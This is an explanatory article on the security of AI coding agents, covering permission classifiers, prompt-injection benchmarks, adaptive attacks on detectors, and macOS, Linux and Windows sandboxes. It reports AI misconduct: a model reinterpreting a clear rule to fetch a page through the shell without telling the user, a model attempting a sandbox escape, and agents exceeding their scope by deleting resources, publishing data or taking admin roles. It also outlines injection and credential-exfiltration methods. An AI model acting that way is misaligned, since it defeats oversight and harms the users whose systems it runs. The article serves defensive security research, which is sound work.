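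These users chose their own mode, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve live systems.

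Vorwerck also reports that auto mode blocked at least one call in about 10% of the session transcripts that a team at Gusto analysed, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone might produce a similar figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

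Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then changed auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

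The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. This somewhat overstates the gain because Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the classifier. The result on the unseen attacks alone is better evidence that the changes work against new attacks. Anthropic did not report whether the changes also caused more false alarms.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, built 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex.

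Auto mode can explain very little of Claude's result, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without it. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The comparison with Codex also has limits. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections that both companies build into theirs.

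If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But each scenario ran ten times, so the attempts were not independent. Based on the 72 scenarios alone, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could work. A new kind of attack could succeed more often. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published one against Opus 5 in auto mode on August 26, 2026. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, it succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger notes that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. They do show that zero successes in 720 attempts with one set of attacks gives little assurance against an attacker who designs a different one.

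### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The worst results for auto mode come from a test with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and removing Git branches. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things matched the description, and whether the work affected a high-impact environment. The researchers decided in advance which targets the agent could touch for each request. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and used another Claude model to label the results. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

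The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the permitted targets. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Actions | Out of scope | Allowed anyway | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

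File edits account for 44% of the misses. The test environment kept its lists of jobs, services and stored files in the workspace. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited `objects.json` to remove the file's entry. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary second-tier edit, so the classifier never reviewed it. All but two of the missed edits happened in tasks about stored files.

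The agent used another tool because the first was unavailable, not to avoid the classifier. Codex did much the same when Sophos's software blocked its download. The size of the effect depends on the test environment, since deleting a line from a local file would not normally delete anything in cloud storage. But some teams control live systems through files in a repository, where an unreviewed edit could matter a great deal.

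Even without the file edits, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and blocked almost a third of the permitted ones. In high-impact environments, auto mode as a whole missed 74.7% of harmful actions instead of 88.1%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, 32.8% of tasks ended safely and successfully with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

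Ji and colleagues warn against comparing 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The same caution applies to the tester study. A command to wipe a disk looks dangerous to anyone, but `git branch -d` followed by a colleague's branch name looks like the cleanup the user asked for, and whether it is harmful depends on what the user meant.

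### Rules and facts the reviewer does not have

Part of the problem is that nobody gave the classifier the rules. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 run of the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions, of which the classifier missed 13. When the researchers submitted those 24 again, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

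Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership. A human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess whether the deletions were allowed.

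The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to one named component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to each product's reviewer.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-alarm rate, original request | False-alarm rate, limits stated |
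|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although reducing one usually increases the other. A stronger reviewing model did not reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code had slightly more misses with a stronger model. Claude Code had fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

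Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But these sentences were complete and correct because the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's answer key. A real user would have to think of every relevant limit beforehand, and a user who asks an agent to tidy up may not know that a colleague's files are in the same place.

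A reviewer also needs to know what an action affects. A command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues studied this by running a common review procedure on several models. Reviewers given the limits but no tool outputs missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations. Including the outputs reduced this to 4%.

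Anthropic chose to withhold tool outputs from its classifier as a defence against prompt injection. Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of including these outputs but not the danger, because they did not plant hostile text in them. Anthropic has since found a way to give the classifier some facts without the outputs. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier.

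Sometimes neither the request nor the command shows what will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the project again. The project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, and in one of the paper's workspaces it also removes the source code and the Git history. Anthropic tells its classifier to consider the contents of any script the agent wrote during the session, but a Makefile already in the project would not be in the classifier's input. An approval prompt showing only the command would not help a careful developer either.

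To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites important files. Six existing systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers tested it with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses, so the result does not measure the product as sold.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a container and records its effects. A reviewing model then compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the changes or restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, and the system blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Restoring the container cannot bring back data that has already left it, so Caper runs every command with the network off and gives the reviewer a record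 of any connection the command tried to make.

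## Why might a boundary hold where judgement fails?

Caper's block on network access does not depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic and Willison both want fixed limits like this for the worst risks. The argument for such limits rests on three claims: a boundary blocks an action whatever the reason for it, attackers can adapt to a detector much more easily than to a boundary, and an agent with broad authority can be led to misuse it. All three are fairly sound, but they support containment only against harm that requires access to something outside the boundary.

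### A boundary does not depend on intent

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague an email that tricked them into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The email looked like an ordinary request to run something for a teammate and included the prompt, ready to paste. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

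Prompt injection usually arrives in a web page or a file, so a detector can look for a mismatch between what the agent does and what the user asked for. In this case the instruction came from the user, so there was no mismatch to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Either blocking connections to unapproved servers or keeping the credentials folder out of the agent's reach would have stopped the upload, whether the employee was careless, malicious or deceived.

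The 25 runs measure how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails or how well a differently worded prompt would work.

Anthropic's conclusion that only the agent's environment could have stopped this attack is a little too strong. A detector can also apply a rule regardless of what the user wants, and auto mode's current ban on sending secrets to outsiders might have caught the upload. But the classifier would still have to recognise that an encoded file in the middle of a setup script was a secret, whereas a block on unknown servers works the same way whatever the file contains.

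When Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might act on it. They added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. The same text had been an attack in the email, a request when the employee pasted it, and a research sample in Slack, and a detector has to tell these cases apart.

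The claim also applies to a model that misbehaves without an attacker. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5 and its earlier versions, and found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. In one case, the model had been given written instructions not to fetch web pages with shell commands. In its reasoning, it called the rule unambiguous, then settled on a reading under which the rule did not apply, and it fetched the page without telling the user.

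In another case, an earlier version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one that had worked for a different Claude model in some training environments. This sandbox did not have the same flaw, and the request failed. Escaping required an actual flaw in the sandbox, so the model could not argue its way out as it could with a written rule.

### Attackers adapt to detectors

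Published tests of detectors often use a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations instead designed attacks around each defence. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its own rules. The defences included special prompts, extra training on known attacks, separate detectors and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

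Nasr and colleagues' attacks all worked by trial and error. The attacker tries some wordings, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. They automated this in three ways: by calculating which changes to the text would help, by training a model to write attacks, and by having a model repeatedly alter the most successful attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. The chosen method succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

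The automated attacks beat three of the four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections did not look malicious. One presented deleting a file as a routine company procedure. A detector strict enough to flag that message would also flag many genuine ones, so the attacker can exploit the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. One of the defences runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know this design, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

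These results are from 2025, and newer models are much harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues also made the attacker's job easier than usual. They gave the automated attacks on detectors the detector's confidence score after each try, which someone writing a malicious web page would not normally see. They also allowed the attacks a large amount of computing because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. The 90% figure is therefore not a forecast of how often attacks would succeed on a developer's laptop. They still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

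Later figures show both the improvement and the remaining problem. On a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

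*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An older model's results are a better check on the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, and the rate rose steeply with repeated attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
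|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much the success rate rises with repeated attempts, mainly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 90% of the scenarios in a test are immune and each attack on the remaining 10% has a 1% chance of working. The average success rate is 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only 6.3% of them, and the figure can never exceed 10%. Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts. The gap for Opus 4.7 may not mean much, because "about 0.1%" could be a rounded 0.05%, which would give 4.9% after 100 independent attempts.

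How often hijacking attempts succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A coding agent that also controls a browser could therefore be easier to hijack than its results on coding tasks suggest. Of the four developers VentureBeat compared, only Anthropic had published how success rises with repeated attempts.

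The best evidence against the claim is how quickly the models are improving. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that its results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers.

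If this continues, prompt injection could become too unreliable for most attackers to bother with. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and a malicious page that thousands of agents read gives its author thousands of attempts. The attacks in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode were also optimised against Opus 4.7, not against any of the models tested.

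Repeated attempts are much less useful against a boundary than against judgement. A sandbox that blocks connections to an unknown server blocks the hundredth attempt as it did the first, however the attacker words the page. Saltzer and Schroeder drew a similar distinction in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It is easy to calculate the effort needed to guess a four-letter password, because there are 456,976 possibilities. Other protections may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic trying, so an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in their implementation.

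Attackers can adapt to boundaries too, by searching for bugs. A bug in a widely used sandbox could work every time, on every machine that runs the same version. Saltzer and Schroeder say it is very hard to estimate how long such a search would take. Anthropic can measure that attacks succeed against a model 5–6% of the time, but nobody can give a comparable figure for undiscovered bugs in a sandbox.

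### The agent as a confused deputy

An attacker who injects an instruction needs no access of their own, because the agent already has the developer's. A program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority is called a confused deputy.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates the problem with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user did not have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

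The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but the compiler now had authority from two sources, its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the output, and could not specify which to use. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and file access was not the only kind of authority. Checking filenames would not have worked well either, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to send output there.

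Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. Knowing the name of the billing file would not help a user who had no capability for it.

Coding agents have a harder version of this problem. In the Copilot CLI test, whoever wrote the web page had no right to read `.env.prod`, but the agent did. Hardy's compiler used each file for a fixed purpose, so a programmer could at least have specified which authority went with which file. A language model receives the user's request and the web page in the same input and bases its next action on all of it. A harness could require the model to label each action with the person it was acting for, but an injected instruction could influence the label too.

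It is safer to reduce the agent's authority, following the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as giving every program and user only the privileges needed for the job. They recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. Nobody has to foresee how an error will happen for this limit to work. An agent fixing the layout of a web page needs the project folder and perhaps a test server, but not cloud credentials. If those credentials are absent from its session, no instruction can make the agent send them.

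The phishing exercise shows why tracing a request to its source is not enough. The employee was entitled to read the credentials, and the request did come from the employee, so a system that correctly identified the source would have allowed the upload. Least privilege would have stopped the upload if someone had set up the session without those credentials.

Capabilities do not remove the problem entirely. If an agent can read customer records for one part of a task and post to a website for another, an injected instruction can still lead it to post the records there.

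### When the argument works

Some harmful results require access to a particular resource, such as a credentials file or an outside server. If a mechanism outside the agent checks every attempt to reach that resource, and its policy refuses access, the result cannot happen, whatever the agent has read or is trying to do. This is a stronger guarantee than a detector can give, but it holds only if the mechanism covers every path, the policy is right and the harm requires crossing the boundary.

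Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement to cover every path. The system must check every access to every object for authority, during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The web page that Opus 5 fetched against instructions is a small example of what happens when a path is left unchecked. Its web-fetching tool could not get the page, but the model could still reach it through the shell, and only a written rule prohibited that.

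Saltzer and Schroeder also advise being suspicious of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A session-long approval of `rm` in Copilot CLI is such a remembered result.

A boundary can also depend on judgement if it allows exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get a command run without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no process outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, because any failure during its startup made the product unusable, but kept the agent's code execution inside.

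Even a working boundary enforces only what somebody configured, which may differ from what they believe they configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing access by default and listing what is allowed, partly because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an allowlist omits a server the agent needs, its work fails and someone soon finds out, whereas everything appears to work when a denylist omits a dangerous server. An allowlist that is too broad can still go unnoticed, since nobody is likely to complain about access they don't need.

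Least privilege also depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. Hardy's compiler did much the same thing every day, whereas a coding agent may edit a stylesheet and repair a deployment script on the same day. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A team that tires of this may grant broad access once and never revisit it.

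### Harm from permitted actions

A boundary cannot distinguish good uses of what it permits from bad ones, and this is the hardest objection to containment to answer. An allowlist that includes a website permits everything a program can do there. Anthropic learned this when an outsider showed that Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to function.

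Anthropic says auto mode stopped three actions by Claude inside the company, and these show how far the objection applies. In one, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run together) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control.

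Tighter boundaries could have prevented much of this. An administrator could block the public site, let the agent stop only its own jobs, and give it an account that cannot grant administrative roles. Part of the objection is therefore about boundaries that are too coarse. Anthropic similarly says that an agent that can only read a database is safe to use in many more places than one that can also write to the live system.

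But a boundary has to allow whatever the task requires. An agent that clears out old jobs has to be able to delete jobs, and if the user is also allowed to delete a colleague's jobs, the permissions don't indicate which ones the user meant. The ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested had this problem. A sandbox would not have prevented a mistaken deletion that the agent was permitted to make, although a backup might have made it possible to recover the jobs.

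How much a boundary helps depends on the agent's work. For an agent editing a local project, the worst outcomes are probably stolen keys and damage to other systems, and a boundary can prevent both. An agent that administers live systems can do most of its damage with permissions it needs every day. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole. For example, a perfect sandbox could create false confidence if the agent inside it has the production database password.

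### Fixed limits or a better reviewer?

On the day Anthropic announced auto mode, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. He also noted that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages listed in a project's requirements file. If the file does not specify exact versions, the agent could install one that an attacker has tampered with, and such an attack had affected the Python package LiteLLM that morning.

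A sandbox's advantage is that its decision depends on the file or server the agent tries to reach, not on any persuasive text an attacker has written. Determinism alone is not enough. A command denylist is deterministic, but a short Python script can get around it, and a classifier that always gave the same answer to the same input could still be fooled by new wording. A sandbox would not necessarily have kept out a malicious package, since developers usually need access to the package library, but it would have limited what the package could steal once it ran.

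Anthropic's case for auto mode starts from how people review commands now. In its test with paid reviewers, the classifier caught many more of the dangerous commands than the reviewers did, and its usage data suggest that many developers avoid reviewing commands at all. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, so they allowed nearly any command. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

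These arguments are compatible, because Anthropic compares a classifier with approval prompts while Willison compares it with a sandbox. Anthropic advises designers to start with containment, and describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The usage data raise a practical problem for Willison's position. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that protection had to be easy enough to use that people would apply it routinely and correctly. If a sandbox keeps breaking builds, some developers will switch it off, as they have switched off approval prompts. A classifier would then be much better than nothing. But Anthropic's figures are about prompts, and a well-configured sandbox might interrupt people less.

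## How do sandboxes on developer machines work?

The kernel, the core of the operating system, usually enforces a sandbox's limits, as it handles every request to open a file or a connection. The sandboxes built into coding agents are good at limiting which files a command can change, and most also limit its network access, but by default they tend to let it read nearly every file on the computer. A virtual machine can hide the developer's other files completely, but the agent inside can still use the project and anything else the developer shares with it.

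Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to run its tests. One test script contains a line that reads the developer's private SSH key from `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` and another that sends it to an attacker's server. These lines may never enter the model's context, because the agent only has to run the test command.

Without a sandbox, the script has the developer's privileges, so it can read the key and connect to the server. An approval prompt would show only a command such as `npm test`. Claude Code asks before its file tools access anything outside the project folder, but Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user can.

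Four kinds of isolation can change this result:

| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | The kernel, and every real file the rules leave visible |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and any folders the user attaches |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, for a small set of requests, and attached folders |
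| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | The hypervisor, attached folders and any open ports |

The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers isolate less well than small virtual machines, but says the comparison with the macOS sandbox is an open question that depends on the attacker. Settings also matter, since a virtual machine with the whole home folder attached would expose the SSH key, while a strict process sandbox would not.

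### Process sandboxes

In a process sandbox, the kernel applies extra limits to one command and to every program that command starts. The command still runs directly on the developer's computer and uses the real project files.

On macOS, this feature is called Seatbelt. Codex writes a profile of what a command may do, then uses the system tool `sandbox-exec` to run the command under that profile. When the command or one of its child processes tries to open a file, the kernel checks the profile as well as the user's ordinary permissions.

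Linux sandboxes combine several features. Bubblewrap, a small open-source tool, uses namespaces, which give a process its own view of part of the system. It can make some folders writable and others read-only, and hide the rest from the sandboxed process. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside. Claude Code adds a single connection through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and controls which domains a command may contact.

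Seccomp can block a whole type of system call, but it cannot filter by filename, because it receives only the memory address where the name is stored. Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp together by default. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, starts Windows programs through such a socket. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox can block these launches only if the user has installed the filter.

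Landlock lets a program restrict its own access to folders or network ports, and that of any processes it starts. The program needs no administrator rights to do this and cannot lift the restrictions later. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source agent sandbox built on Landlock. The sandbox's restrictions last until the process ends.

Similar rules can behave differently on macOS and Linux. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate tool that can put all of Claude Code inside a process sandbox, blocks writes to `.git/hooks`. Git automatically runs the scripts in that folder, so an agent that could edit them could plant commands that the developer would later trigger. On macOS, the kernel checks this rule at each write, so it also covers repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the blocked paths only once, at launch. According to Anthropic's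 *Choose a sandbox environment*, the list does not cover a repository that the agent clones afterwards.

All these features depend on the host's kernel, so a sandboxed command that exploits a kernel flaw may escape.

### What the main products allow by default

Many harnesses have no sandbox of this kind. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. Their safety controls ranged from limits on cost and the number of steps in Mini-SWE-Agent to operating-system sandboxes on three platforms in Codex.

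Three of the major products differ considerably in their default settings:

| | Codex CLI (mid-2026) | Claude Code (late 2026) | Gemini CLI on macOS (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No | No, for the sandbox around the whole program |
| What it covers | File edits and commands | Shell commands and the programs they start | The whole program |
| Files a command may read | Almost all the user's files | Almost all the user's files | Most of the user's files |
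| Files a command may write | Workspace and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Workspace, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Project folder |
| Servers a command may reach | None without approval | None until the user or a rule allows the domain | Any |

The Claude Code and Gemini CLI columns show the settings that apply once the user has turned the sandbox on. The Claude Code rule on reading, which allows reads of the entire computer except certain denied directories, comes from the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The Gemini CLI column describes the default Seatbelt profile, `permissive-open`. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* also lists stricter profiles that restrict reading or send network traffic through a proxy, and a separate system that sandboxes individual tool calls.

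The test script can read the SSH key in all three products. In Codex, it fails to send the key because commands have no network access. In Claude Code with the sandbox on and manual approval, the connection attempt prompts the user to approve the attacker's domain, and the key stays on the machine if the user refuses. In auto mode, the agent lists the servers that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. A server that appears only in the test script would probably not be on that list. In Gemini CLI under `permissive-open`, the script sends the key even though the sandbox is on.

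Network limits can therefore protect a secret that a command can read, but only partly. The script could print the key in the test output, which the harness would send to the model's provider. It could also save the key in the workspace, where the developer might later publish it by accident.

Blocking the read is safer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex users can block reads of a path by setting its permission to `none`. Claude Code has a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading home folders and attached drives but keeps the working folders readable. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, recommends starting with a different Claude Code setting, which hides specified credential files and variables.

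Vendors probably allow such broad read access because builds need compilers, libraries and configuration files that are scattered around a developer's machine, and a missing one can break a build in confusing ways. OpenAI ran into this problem when it built its Windows sandbox.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent whose commands can reach any server can send out the files it reads. If its commands can write anywhere, it can change a system file so that a later program runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

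### What the built-in sandboxes leave out

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from commands does not hide it from the Read tool. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session, have the user's full access. Local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, have the same access. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

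The sandbox may also be off when the user thinks it is on. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, though a setting makes it exit instead. It cannot sandbox commands on native Windows, so Windows users need WSL2 or another form of isolation.

When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, and in auto mode the classifier reviews it. But if the user has written a rule allowing every `curl` command, that rule also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Many users have written such rules, so this exception could matter in practice. A strict mode turns off the retries.

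When the sandbox blocks a command, Gemini CLI shows the user which extra folders or network access the command needs and, if the user agrees, grants that access for that run only. The user still has to judge the request, but a mistaken approval grants less access than running the command without a sandbox.

### Fewer approval prompts

In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. In auto-allow mode, the harness runs most sandboxed commands without prompting the user, because the kernel limits what they can do. Users can instead keep the ordinary prompts and use the sandbox as an extra layer of protection.

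This is good evidence that a sandbox can interrupt people less than manual approval does. But Anthropic's employees may have had better-configured projects than other users, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. The remaining prompts may also deserve more attention, since many are for commands that need access to something outside the sandbox.

### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

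When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. Wiesen describes three Windows features that the team considered and rejected.

AppContainer gives an app strong isolation if its developers know in advance what it needs. A coding agent uses whatever programs a task requires, so nobody could list what it will need beforehand.

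Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It would have been a much stronger boundary, but Codex needed to work on the user's real project with the user's own tools. Windows Home also does not include Windows Sandbox.

Mandatory Integrity Control assigns levels of trust to processes and files, and stops a low-trust process from writing to a file with a higher level. OpenAI could have run Codex as a low-trust process and labelled the workspace low-trust too, but then any other low-trust process on the computer could also have written to the workspace. Google accepted this trade-off in Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox, which puts low-trust labels on the files and folders it needs to write to. The labels remain after the session ends, until the user resets them.

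OpenAI's first working version of the Codex sandbox did not ask for administrator rights. Codex created an identity, `sandbox-write`, that belonged to no real user. It gave this identity permission to write in the workspace but denied it write access to the folders that hold the project's Git history and the agent's configuration.

Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges. With this type, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a list attached to the token have permission to write to the file. The list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone. A sandboxed command could therefore change the project but not the user's documents, although it could still write to any folder that was writable by Everyone.

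The network limits were much weaker. Setting up Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, so Codex instead changed environment variables that each command inherited. These sent web traffic to a proxy address that didn't work and made Git connections over SSH fail immediately. Codex also put fake `ssh` and `scp` programs where the shell would find them before the real ones.

Most common tools follow these settings, so Git and package installers failed, and the user had to approve any internet access. But the malicious test script could ignore the settings and connect directly. Some harmless programs would have done the same because they have their own networking code. Wiesen called the limits "advisory" and considered them too weak for an attacker's code.

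The team wanted to use the firewall instead, but could not write a rule that applied only to sandboxed commands. Windows Firewall could not match the artificial identity on the token. A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover the Git and Python processes that Codex started, and a rule for `python.exe` would affect the developer's own Python programs. A rule for the user's account would apply to everything the developer ran.

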